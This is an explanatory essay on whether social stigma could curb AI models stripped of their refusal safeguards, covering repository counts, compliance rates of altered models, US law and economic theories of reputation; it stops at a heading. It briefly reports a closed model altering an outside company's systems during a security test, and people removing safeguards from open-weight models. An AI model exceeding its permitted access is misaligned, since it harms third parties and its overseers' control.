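# Social Stigma as a Way to Restrict Unsafe AI Models

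## Unrestricted AI models and the limits of the law

Social stigma is a mark of disgrace that lowers a person's or organisation's standing. If unsafe AI models were stigmatised, colleagues, customers, employers and friends would think less of anyone who used, altered or distributed them, and some people would avoid the models for fear of that reaction. The main reason to consider stigma is that law, the usual tool, is poorly suited to some of these models, because copies are already on private computers in many countries and no company or government can switch them off.

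Most of the models in question are language models, programs that produce text and computer code in answer to a written request. A model stores what it has learned in its weights (also called parameters), a very long list of numbers. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users reach the model over the internet. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, explains that this developer can restrict or withdraw the model and can see who is using it for what. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and nobody can recall the model after its release.

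Developers usually train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a bomb or malicious software. Other people can remove these safeguards from open-weight models. An unrestricted model is one that somebody has altered, or built from the start, to rarely refuse requests.

### Unsafe, unrestricted, unsanctioned

A model can be unsafe, unrestricted or unapproved without being either of the other two, though arguments about these models often treat all three as a single complaint.

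A model can be unsafe, meaning likely to cause or enable harm, even with its safeguards in place and its developer's approval. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that Meta offers to the public, altered an outside company's internal systems during a security test after a contractor's configuration mistake gave it internet access. No one had removed the model's safeguards. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) reports that someone used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

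A novelist might run a small altered model on a laptop because the ordinary version won't write murder scenes. This model is unrestricted, but it is not unsanctioned if its licence permits alteration and nobody else claims authority over its use. It is also not very unsafe, because a small model with little information about chemistry can't help a poisoner much, even if it answers every question.

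A model is unsanctioned when someone uses it without approval from a body that claims authority over its use, such as a government, an employer or the developer. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 different restrictions on users in the policies of 30 developers. Eight of the developers forbid medical advice. Someone who asks one of these developers' models how to treat a mild sunburn breaks the rules, even though the model has all its safeguards and nobody is harmed.

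Unrestricted models are often unsafe. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that when the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, the two whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. But restricted models can be unsafe too. About a third of all the responses in that trial gave real assistance beyond what a web search would return, and 25 of the 27 models still had their safeguards.

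Anyone who wants to stigmatize a class of models has to decide which property to stigmatize. Disapproval of unapproved use would affect the person with the sunburn, while disapproval of missing safeguards would affect the novelist, as well as security staff who use unrestricted models to test their own defences.

### How many there are and how capable they are

Nobody knows how many people use unrestricted models. There are better figures for how many models are available, because most are shared on Hugging Face, the main website for hosting AI models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for words associated with unrestricted models and found 8,608 repositories (uploaded packages). This count is imprecise because the search terms included "roleplay", which probably matched some models intended only for interactive fiction. The paper's test of how models behave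 is more informative. On average, 20 of the altered models complied with 80.0 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models.

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched more broadly, used an AI classifier to remove false matches, and counted 12,360 repositories uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these were original altered models, and another 8,164 were compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. People uploaded about 89 original altered models a month before November 2025 and, as the work has become easier, about 338 a month since then.

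A third count, from Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, looks lower, at more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with tags that mark them as stripped of safeguards. It covers a few specific tags at one moment, while 10a Labs searched on dozens of terms and added up more than two years of uploads, so the difference does not mean that the supply halved over the summer. The three counts give little information about intent. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that build on unrestricted models. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve either good or bad purposes.

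The models have also become much more capable. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) reported a longer lag on hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. British and American government testers had earlier found that Kimi K3, the previous version of Moonshot's model, reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the strongest American systems reached step 28.5.

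By next summer, unmonitored models will probably be able to do whatever closed models can do today under their developers' supervision. The one thing slowing this is the hardware required. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so a private user would need rented or institutional hardware to run it. *Guardrails Under Test* treats this as a logistical barrier that disappears as soon as someone with the means offers a version stripped of its safeguards as a service.

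### Why the law has little to hold on to

If a government decided that an altered model was too dangerous to circulate, it could order Hugging Face to delete the model's page, and Hugging Face occasionally deletes such models voluntarily. But according to 10a Labs, other users repackage each original 2.4 times on average, under different accounts and on different sites. Deleting the first upload does not remove those copies or the ones saved on people's own disks.

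Enforcement also needs evidence, and private use produces hardly any. A person who runs a model at home has no account with a company that could log the requests or cut off access. The developer's licence may well forbid what the person is doing. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey publish the weights of their main models with use restrictions attached, but a developer that never sees the requests has no way to notice a breach.

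National borders also limit what the law can do. China requires companies that run generative AI services to act against illegal use, and its 2024 guidance lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including the subversion of state power. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government also regulates access to unrestricted models on ModelScope, a Chinese site comparable to Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose their use policies to regulators, but Klyman found nothing in it that requires developers to enforce those policies. These governments disagree about what a model should refuse, and a model that one government keeps off its own country's sites is easy to download from another country's.

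MacCarthy thinks these limits are overstated. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some offenders escape, and a ban on dangerous open-weight models would work in the same imperfect way. Most users would still need to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would drive the models underground, where ordinary companies would have little interest in them. On this view, the ban would still not reach offshore servers and customers, and dealing with those would require cooperation with China.

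This argument is convincing for the largest models, which need the kind of hardware that big companies own, but much less so for small ones. About 41 percent of the repositories in 10a Labs' count hold models of three to eight billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop. Cloud companies also have few unrestricted models to shut down at present. When Sokhansanj looked through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models that run on other people's servers, one of its 529 models was unrestricted. Part of the effect MacCarthy hopes for would also come from stigma rather than enforcement, as when a company avoids a banned model because it doesn't want to be associated with the model's other users.

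### Whom the present laws bind

American law on AI models mainly applies to a few large developers. The details of New York's and California's statutes come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and those of the Illinois audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). A "frontier" model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day.

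| Measure | Whom it binds | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
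| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Federal pre-release testing framework | Developers of the most capable closed models, if they agree to take part | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Reportedly final since August 2026, unpublished |

Nothing in the table imposes a duty on people who alter downloaded models, accounts that repackage them, or people who run them. A hobbyist with no revenue falls far below New York's threshold. Ordinary criminal law still covers what people do with a model's output, so someone who uses an unrestricted model to write fraudulent letters has committed fraud. But this helps only after the harm, and only if the police can trace it. Criminal law has not kept the tools out of circulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report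 2025*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common means of making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some of them.

The federal framework, set up by an executive order of June 2, 2026, expressly creates no mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) called a licence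 requirement of that breadth unprecedented, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The department lifted the controls after about three weeks, and Fable 5 returned to all users, according to *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, by the security company Corgea. While the controls were in force, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of such controls makes the "voluntary" framework voluntary in name only.

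The government has shown that it can get a closed model off the market in a day, which it could do because Anthropic held the weights. The same letter would have achieved nothing if sent to a company that had already published its weights. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the federal framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Several senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, that unpredictable treatment of American models gives buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. If they are right, pressure on closed models leads some users to switch to open-weight models that the law can't reach.

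The US government has done little about open-weight models directly. A Biden administration export rule of January 2025 covered some closed weights but exempted published ones (*The Open-Weight Paradox*). Under Trump, some officials tried to restrict Chinese open models, but colleagues who feared for innovation blocked each attempt, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In August 2026, officials told AI companies that they were considering whether to extend the testing framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). There was still no ban as of mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

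Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which was law at that point. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and would also cover "derivative models", meaning altered or compressed versions of the Chinese originals. Of these American texts, this section comes closest to regulating downstream modification, but it places the duty on the buyer, so someone who removes the safeguards from a Chinese model and posts the result would not violate it.

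The most effective measure so far restricts access to computing power. Since November 19 Chinese companies have needed American licences to use large numbers of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The capability gap might then widen again, though models already in circulation would remain as capable as they are now. Businesses would oppose any restriction on publishing models. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in early December to preserve access to open-weight models. A restriction could also face a constitutional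 challenge, since it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

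## What stigma is and who proposes using it on AI

The ancient Greeks cut or burnt signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that other people would know to avoid them, and they called such a sign a stigma. The word now means the disgrace rather than the scar. In 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma*, defined it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", one that makes others see a person as tainted rather than ordinary. He added that whether an attribute is discrediting depends on what people expect of the person who has it. He quotes a professional criminal who used to look over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case anyone who knew him saw him go in. Similarly, running an unrestricted AI model is part of a security tester's job, but it may discredit a primary school teacher.

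Researchers went on to use the word so broadly that two American sociologists, Link and Phelan (2001), tried to define it more precisely in *Conceptualizing Stigma*. In their definition, stigma occurs when people label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype and separate "us" from "them", and the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination, such as being turned down by an employer or landlord. It also requires that the labellers have enough social, economic or political power to harm those they label.

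Link and Phelan describe an earlier experiment in which half the participants read about a man labeled a former mental patient and the other half read about a former back-pain patient. Participants who believed that mental patients are dangerous rejected the first man, but the same belief had no effect on how people treated the second. The label's effect therefore depended on a belief that readers already held. Most people have probably never heard of an "unrestricted model", so a campaign against these models would have to persuade people that they are dangerous as well as introduce the label.

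Campaigners are most likely to miss the requirement that stigmatisers have power. Link and Phelan imagine patients in a psychiatric programme who call some of the staff "pill pushers", think of them as cold and arrogant, joke about them and avoid talking to them. The patients do everything that stigmatisers do, but the staff don't become a stigmatised group because the patients have no control over anybody's job, housing or medical care. For the same reason, lawyers and politicians are not stigmatised, despite many unkind stereotypes about them.

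### What stigma is not

People can feel guilty even when no one else knows what they did. Someone who uses an altered model in private, for example, may feel guilty about it for years without losing any standing with others. *Shame and Modernity* (Braithwaite 1993) follows the sociologist Norbert Elias in treating guilt as shame whose origin in other people's reactions the person has forgotten.

Embarrassment needs an audience, real or imagined, but it passes quickly and usually concerns a slip rather than a person's character. A person can be criticised for doing something wrong and keep much the same standing. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy, generally with a demand attached, and it can end as soon as the company gives in. A formal penalty, such as a fine or a dismissal, has a known size and comes from an authority that follows a procedure. The criminologist Braithwaite complains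 that modern punishment has lost most of its connection with shame, so that people come to think they are entitled to break the law as long as they accept the penalty.

These reactions often occur together, and any of them may grow into stigma. In practice, stigma differs from them in how long the loss lasts and how far it spreads. It affects parts of people's lives that have nothing to do with what they did.

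The definitions above are about people, but stigmatising AI may mean attaching disgrace to the act of using a model, the person who uses it, the model itself, or the company behind it. Stigma attached to users, unlike stigma attached to the act, remains after they stop using the model. A model has no reputation to lose, so disapproval of it has an effect only when it extends to somebody who makes, hosts, sells or uses it. A company that loses its reputation can also lose customers, recruits and investors. But it can drop the product, change its name or blame a supplier, while individuals find it much harder to distance themselves from their past.

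### Casting out or letting back in

Braithwaite distinguishes two ways of shaming wrongdoers. Reintegrative shaming condemns the deed while still respecting the offender, and it ends with an apology, forgiveness or some other sign that the matter is over. What he calls stigmatisation turns the offender into an outcast whom others see only as a criminal. Braithwaite thinks that reintegrative shaming prevents crime and that stigmatisation can increase it, because outcasts join criminal subcultures where they learn to justify acts they would once have found unthinkable.

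Braithwaite notes that at public executions in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, condemned people often cursed the judge instead of repenting, and the crowd cheered them. In 1653 an Amsterdam court had a man named Gillis Nicaes whipped and branded, and he left the scaffold shouting that he would now do wrong a hundred times more. Braithwaite also points out that crime in the West fell during the nineteenth century, as punishment became less brutal, and rose again from the 1960s, after shaming had weakened and some of the old practice of casting offenders out had returned. So much else changed over those centuries that this pattern doesn't prove much. It is still plausible that stigma drives people toward others who approve of them, and this matters for AI because anyone can join an online community of people who share altered models.

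He also argues that shame works best when it comes from people who matter to us, whether or not they live nearby. He cared more about what Gilbert Geis, a fellow criminologist, thought of him than about what his next-door neighbour did. Goffman had already described people who fail to meet others' standards but aren't bothered, because they think the others are at fault. Goffman believed this indifference was becoming rare in 1960s America, where most stigmatised people held the same standards as those who looked down on them. It may be more common among people who regard an AI model's refusals as censorship.

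Braithwaite warns in *shame and pride management* that attempts to make environmental crime shameful can fail if they create "business subcultures of resistance" to regulation.

### Trying the definitions on three people and companies

Suppose an employee secretly uses a chatbot on her own phone after her employer has banned it. Goffman would call her "discreditable" because she is hiding something, whereas a "discredited" person knows that others already know. If a colleague finds out, the employee will probably be embarrassed and her employer may formally discipline her, but very little of this is stigma. There is no common insulting name for people like her, and colleagues who do the same thing won't think of her as one of "them". It would become stigma if other employers heard about it and refused for years to trust her with confidential files.

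A man who makes sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people generated with AI, would fit the full definition of stigma much more closely once he was publicly identified. People would call him a predator and assume he was dangerous in other ways, and a school or an employer could exclude him, which is the kind of power Link and Phelan require. Until then he is discreditable, like the employee, but has a far stronger reason to keep quiet. The disgrace comes from what he did to the person in the pictures, so people would condemn him just as much if he had tricked a model with all its safeguards into making them. Stigma against deepfakes therefore discourages one use of AI, and it affects unrestricted models only to the extent that people want them for that use.

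The hardest of the three to classify is a company that builds its customer service software on a distrusted foreign model, say a Chinese open-weight one. The label, the stereotype (spying, censorship) and the division into "us" and "them" already exist. If customers return when the company switches to an American model, they were objecting to a product, as they might object to a supplier with poor security. If they still think of the company as disloyal, the stigma has attached to the company itself. A ban on purchases by the Defense Department, like the one in the Senate's defence bill, would hurt the company more than gossip would, but it is a formal rule rather than stigma. In Shanghai the same choice of model would attract no attention. The stigma could also spread to the wrong people. Goffman lists race, nation and religion as a separate type of stigma, which marks every member of a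 group, and distrust of a Chinese model could easily become distrust of Chinese engineers who had nothing to do with it.

### Miller's case against the people who build AI

In May 2023 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, published an essay arguing that a moral backlash could slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He thought that decades of films like *The Terminator* had already prepared the public to fear AI, and that job losses, AI pornography and violent misuse would turn this fear into outrage at the people and companies responsible.

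Miller then described what the industry would lose. Researchers would leave, because they could earn good money in computer games or cybersecurity without making their parents ashamed. Investors who already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling would avoid AI too. A disgraced small laboratory would damage the reputation of the large corporation that owned or backed it, until the corporation got rid of it. Banks, law firms, cloud computing companies and even caterers would stop taking AI companies' business. He also thinks that laws against AGI would not hold without stigma to support them.

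In the essay, Miller predicted the backlash but took no position on whether it would be good. When a reader asked about this, he replied that he would probably end up recommending it as "much faster, more effective, and more globally applicable" than formal regulation. In later comments he argued that people who build, fund or defend AGI should be called evil and ostracised. After some months of shame, he said, they should be offered redemption if they expose what their former employers are doing and join the campaign.

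Miller's offer of redemption resembles Braithwaite's reintegrative shaming, except that Miller wants to take away other people's respect for the offender first, while Braithwaite wants the offender to keep it throughout. Several people in the same online discussion objected on roughly Braithwaite's grounds. One proposed telling researchers that their work is evil without telling them that they are evil. After others had brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who counted himself among the intended targets wrote that he doubted the tactic would work. He added that the thread gave him no wish to deal with people who held such views. This is only one person's reaction, though it is the one Braithwaite's theory predicts. Miller replied that safety researchers had tried respectful persuasion for a decade and the companies had carried on regardless.

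### How strong and how widely shared it would have to be

A commenter named Micah replied to the original essay that stigma would hinder AI only if it were about as strong and universal as the stigma on incest or child molestation, to the point where it is hard to find anyone who will even discuss the subject. Micah argued that under anything weaker, including ordinary outrage, large communities would carry on, as people who work on cryptocurrency and gene editing have done. Micah's main example was pornography, which makes a great deal of money even though many people look down on it.

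Miller replied that pornography is cheap to make. A couple of performers, a small crew and a few thousand dollars of equipment are enough, so a huge number of small producers can work without mainstream approval. Building advanced AI takes tens of millions of dollars, skilled staff and rented computers, and people can withhold each of these in disgust. Another commenter offered cybercrime as a harder case. It takes more skill than pornography and carries more stigma, but it still flourishes, and some governments tolerate it.

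Miller's answer is good when applied to companies like OpenAI, but for unrestricted models it supports Micah, because altering a model that someone else trained needs no investors or large staff. The economics are the same as in pornography, including the reliance on a few big websites that host other people's work.

Micah's threshold seems too high if the aim is only to reduce use. Micah and Miller were arguing about whether stigma could hold back a whole industry, and a few determined companies in a tolerant country might be enough to defeat that effort. A norm that kept most office workers and students away from unrestricted models would still achieve something, even if thousands of enthusiasts ignored it. Link and Phelan treat stigma as a matter of degree, and there is no reason to expect it to have effects only when it is extreme.

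A different objection was that a small group that condemns the majority will isolate itself. The commenter who raised it said that disapproval does seem to deter people from eating meat in parts of India where most people are vegetarian. Where vegetarians are few, calling meat eaters murderers forces everyone else to decide which side is behaving badly, and they may well pick the accuser. On this view, a movement should use its early credibility to win people over and save condemnation for when most people already agree. Link and Phelan's psychiatric patients are in the same position as the outnumbered vegetarians, since they have all the hostility they need but no way to make it affect the people it is aimed at.

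Miller answered that opponents of AGI are already the majority and don't know it. His critic had seen a survey in which 55 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12 percent disagreed. But agreeing with a survey statement is much easier than shunning relatives who work on AI, which Miller's plan requires. Another participant made a better point in his favour, that attacking meat eating means attacking almost everyone in the audience, whereas hardly anyone builds AI.

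### Taboos on using AI

A campaign against using AI loses that advantage, because it condemns much of the public its organisers are trying to persuade. A campaign against unrestricted models alone would condemn far fewer people, if the organisers kept to that target.

Most of the pressures Miller relies on also would not work on someone who runs a small altered model at home. That person draws no salary for it, has no investors to frighten, and need not tell anyone, whereas AI researchers generally work under their own names. Miller says the people who remained in stigmatised academic fields, such as intelligence research, were the stubborn and thick-skinned ones. He expects AI researchers to give way more easily because they are used to admiration. People who go looking for a model that never refuses are probably closer to the stubborn group, so his observation counts against his argument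 here.

The media scholar Nathan Schneider, in *A case for AI taboos*, starts from how people use AI. A taboo is a prohibition that a culture enforces by custom, and Schneider thinks cultures need some for AI because individuals overestimate their own self-control. He gives the familiar example of people who use AI constantly and are sure they are too careful to fall into its traps. His model is the religious ban on idols, which often forbids far more than worshipping them, because the people who made it did not trust others to stop short of worship.

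He suggests five taboos, and says he isn't certain he would defend them all in the end:

- Don't send other people raw AI output.
- Don't ask for more attention than you have given, for instance by having a bot inflate a few points into a long document.
- Don't give bots names like those of people.
- Don't promote a project until at least one other human being has joined it.
- Don't require workers or students to automate what they do.

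He proposes mild sanctions. They can be compassionate, he writes, "but they must also exact a cost." People already mock someone for posting an enthusiastic chat with an AI, for example, or respond coolly to a love letter pasted from a chatbot. These sanctions are much closer to embarrassment than to stigma as Link and Phelan define it, and they leave the offender free to do better next time.

Nearly all of Schneider's taboos concern things that other people can see. Someone who receives a pasted AI answer can often tell, and may be annoyed. When someone questions an altered model on their own laptop, there is no recipient to notice, and whether they fear disapproval depends partly on the chance of being found out. A taboo in Schneider's sense would also be deliberately too broad, with no exceptions for novelists or security testers, on the theory that people are bad judges of whether they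 are an exception.

No one appears to have published a proposal for stigmatising unrestricted models in particular. Miller wants to stigmatise the developers of the most powerful systems, and has said he wishes there were better words to distinguish them from people who make safe, narrow tools. Schneider's rules apply equally to chatbots with all their safeguards and to altered ones. MacCarthy comes closest by arguing for a ban on dangerous open-weight models, but in his proposal the government acts first and companies' distaste for the models follows.

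## When the fear of disapproval changes a choice

Miller and Schneider both expect people to give something up if others think badly enough of them for doing it. Economists have tried to work out when that happens by adapting a theory of fines and prison that goes back to *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968). In that theory, governments choose how hard to look for offenders and how heavily to punish them. In its simplest version, a person multiplies the chance of punishment by its size and goes ahead if the gain is larger than the result. A one-in-fifty chance of a $5,000 fine costs $100 on average, which would stop someone who expected to gain $80 but not someone who expected to gain $200. A government that wants to save on police can let the chance fall to one in 500 and raise the fine to $50,000 without changing the average cost to the offender.

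Someone who runs an altered AI model at home will hardly ever be fined. Friends, colleagues and clients are more likely than the police to find out, and the fear of losing their respect can act as a deterrent in place of a fine. But a legislature sets a fine in advance, and the amount is the same however many people offend, whereas the loss of respect depends on what people conclude about someone who uses such a model. Their conclusion changes with how many people use one and who those users are.

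### What others infer from a choice

In *Laws and Norms*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025) model a choice between doing the right thing and not doing it. Here, doing the right thing means not using an unrestricted AI model. People differ in how much they mind doing wrong, and others can't observe this directly, so they guess it from what a person does. Everyone wants to be thought well of, partly because it is pleasant and partly because employers, friends and partners prefer people who seem to care about others.

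Leaving out the fine or subsidy that their full version also contains, a person abstains if

v + (weight × visibility × gap) ≥ c

Here v is the person's own aversion to using the model, which would count even if nobody found out, and c is what the person gives up by not using it. Weight is how much the person cares about others' regard. Visibility is the chance that people whose opinion matters to the person see the choice. The gap is the aversion others assume in someone who abstains minus the aversion they assume in a user.

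Bénabou and Tirole use "stigma" to mean others' low opinion of users, which need not involve the exclusion that Link and Phelan describe. They also treat weight and visibility as one quantity, but it helps to separate the two for something people can do in private.

Suppose that aversion is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 1, that c is 0.6 and that the weight is 0.4. People whose aversion is above some cut-off abstain, and the rest use the model. If the cut-off is 0.6, the average aversion is 0.8 among abstainers and 0.3 among users, a gap of 0.5. If the cut-off is 0.4, the averages are 0.7 and 0.2, and the gap is again 0.5. Because aversion is evenly spread, the gap is 0.5 wherever the cut-off falls.

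| Cost of abstaining (c) | How often others see the choice | Reputational gain from abstaining | Share who abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Never | 0 | 40% |
| 0.6 | Always | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.6 | One time in ten | 0.02 | 42% |
| 0.3 | One time in ten | 0.02 | 72% |
| 0.3 | Never | 0 | 70% |

These numbers are invented only to show how the parts fit together. When others always see the choice, a third of the people who would have used the model stop. When others see it one time in ten, only one in thirty stops. To deter a third of them at that low visibility, people would have to care ten times as much about what others think. A government can raise a fine tenfold, but a campaign can't make people care ten times as much about their reputation.

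The fall in c from 0.6 to 0.3 represents the arrival of a better substitute, such as an ordinary model that will write a novelist's murder scenes. It raises abstention by 30 percentage points, and almost none of the increase depends on stigma, as the last row of the table shows. Most people in the third row keep using the model, and some of them may feel ashamed. In *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, the legal scholar Hemel (2025) counts the shame of undeterred people as a harm to society. At low visibility, a campaign could make many people ashamed and change the behaviour of very few.

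### When use becomes common

The gap stays at one half only because of the even spread. A more realistic assumption for something widely considered wrong is that most people are strongly averse to it. Suppose that the density of people at each level of aversion is 2v, so that three quarters of the population have an aversion above 0.5. If everyone with an aversion below t uses the model, users make up t² of the population. Their average aversion is 2t/3, and subtracting this from the average for everyone else leaves a gap of

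2 / (3(1 + t))

When hardly anyone uses the model, the gap is close to 2/3, because an observer assumes that a user has almost no scruples. When nearly everyone uses it, the gap is close to 1/3. It is smaller even though the few people who still abstain look exceptionally principled, because the average user now looks like an ordinary person.

With c at 0.6, the weight at 0.4 and every choice visible, stigma cuts use from 36 percent of people to 17 percent, deterring more than half of potential users. If the model improves until c is 0.9, stigma cuts use from 81 percent to 56 percent, deterring fewer than a third. Open-weight models are improving quickly, which raises c for everybody who might use an altered one. This weakens the effect of disapproval because people gain more from use and because use becomes less disgraceful as it spreads.

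Bénabou and Tirole show that if attitudes follow a bell curve, reputational pressure is weakest when both choices are common, because observers can then infer little about a person from their choice. The pressure is stronger when nearly everyone behaves well, because the few who don't are disgraced. It is also stronger when hardly anyone does, as with donating a kidney to a stranger, because the few who do are admired.

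Some evidence suggests that disapproval returns slowly once it is lost. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of local taxes in Britain. Before the government introduced an unpopular poll tax in 1990, 97 percent of people paid. Evasion then rose to about 15 percent. The government abandoned the poll tax in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009, and it had stayed higher where the revolt against the tax had been strongest. People may simply have got into the habit of not paying, so the study doesn't isolate stigma, but the model does predict a slow recovery.

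### What a clean record is worth

In the formula above, others are equally likely to see someone abstain and to see someone use the model. This is wrong for private use, because nobody can see a person abstain at home. Observers know about the few users who were found out, but they can't tell the remaining users from people who abstain.

Rasmusen (1996), in *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality*, worked out what follows for criminal records. In his main model, people who commit crimes are worth less to employers, for instance because they are more likely to steal. Employers can't see who commits crimes, only who has a conviction. They pay convicted workers what a criminal is worth, and they pay everyone else an average, since the workers without a record include criminals whom the police never caught. The stigma of a conviction is the difference between the two wages:

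y × (1 − θ) / (1 − αθ)

where y is how much more an honest worker is worth than a criminal, θ is the share of people who commit crimes, and α is the chance that a criminal is convicted. If α is one in ten, a conviction costs a worker 99 percent of y when one person in a hundred commits crimes, 53 percent when half do, and 11 percent when nine in ten do. In a society of thieves, a theft conviction hardly distinguishes anyone from the other applicants.

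Rasmusen also shows that an act can carry a stigma even if it does no damage. If less capable workers are more likely to commit crimes, employers will treat a conviction as a sign of low ability. In the same way, a client might reject a consultant who had used an unrestricted model, assuming that careful people avoid such models.

Because the penalty and the crime rate depend on each other, the same population can settle into either of two stable states, one where crime is rare and a conviction is ruinous, or one where crime is common and a conviction is a minor handicap. A small drop in enforcement can move a society from low crime to high crime, and restoring the old level of enforcement doesn't reverse the change. Rasmusen thinks a single large effort, a "big push", might be worthwhile where a steady moderate one is not.

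He offers this as a possible explanation of why American crime kept rising in the 1980s although the number of prisoners per crime more than doubled. The trend is weak evidence because many other things affect crime rates. He also concedes that the effect needs large numbers, since a criminal record loses little of its meaning if the share of criminals rises from one percent to five. This suggests that dilution is a minor problem while few people use unrestricted models, but a more serious one for tools like unapproved chatbots at work, if most of the office uses them.

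We can apply Rasmusen's fraction to the first illustration, in which aversion is evenly spread. If others discover one user in ten and can't tell the rest from people who abstain, stigma raises abstention from 40 percent to just under 41 percent, instead of the 42 percent in the table. Fluet and Mungan make the same point about law enforcement in general. When the authorities seldom catch offenders, a clean record is weak evidence of innocence, so when detection falls, the reputational penalty for an offence falls by a larger proportion.

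Stigma means that punishments with the same expected penalty can deter by different amounts, unlike in the simple version of Becker's approach, where a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of conviction. In one of Rasmusen's examples, a penalty of 20 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction has the same expected penalty as a penalty of 4 with a one-in-two chance. The second combination deters more because stigma is both more likely and larger.

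### When too many people are exposed

Harel and Klement (2007) argue in *The Economics of Stigma* that exposing more offenders can make stigma a weaker deterrent. In their model, people look for law-abiding partners to trade or socialise with, and the search gets harder as more offenders are detected. Suppose that a client refuses to hire any programmer with a record of using unrestricted models. If one programmer in fifty has a record, the client hardly notices the restriction. If half do, the client has to approach two programmers on average to find one without a record, and if four in five do, the client has to approach five. At some point the client gives up and hires programmers regardless of their record.

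Harel and Klement distinguish willing stigmatisers, who avoid anyone they believe has committed an offence, detected or not, from unwilling ones. Extra detection can reduce deterrence if unwilling stigmatisers are a large enough share of the population. That condition is plausible for AI, because many people would go along with avoiding a known user of altered models but feel no disgust, and would welcome an excuse to stop.

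The two arguments apply at different levels of detection. When others almost never find out about private use, a few more discoveries make a clean record more informative, which strengthens stigma. The search problem begins only when a large share of the people one might deal with have a record. With unrestricted models, that could happen suddenly if, for example, somebody published the customer list of a popular service.

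*Stigma and Social Control*, a theoretical paper on crime, argues that stigma does less harm to each person as more people are stigmatised, and that long-lasting stigma leads to more crime. This is probably because stigmatised people accumulate when nobody is let back in, so each of them stands out less. That would give a campaigner who cared only about deterrence a reason to forgive offenders, in addition to Braithwaite's.

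*Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, a psychological study, tests the idea that hearing the same story repeatedly dulls people's emotional reaction to it, while hearing it from many different sources tells them that others condemn it. If both effects hold, a campaign that repeats one scandal through many outlets weakens the audience's own reaction while showing them that others disapprove.

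### Why harsh condemnation of a common act fails

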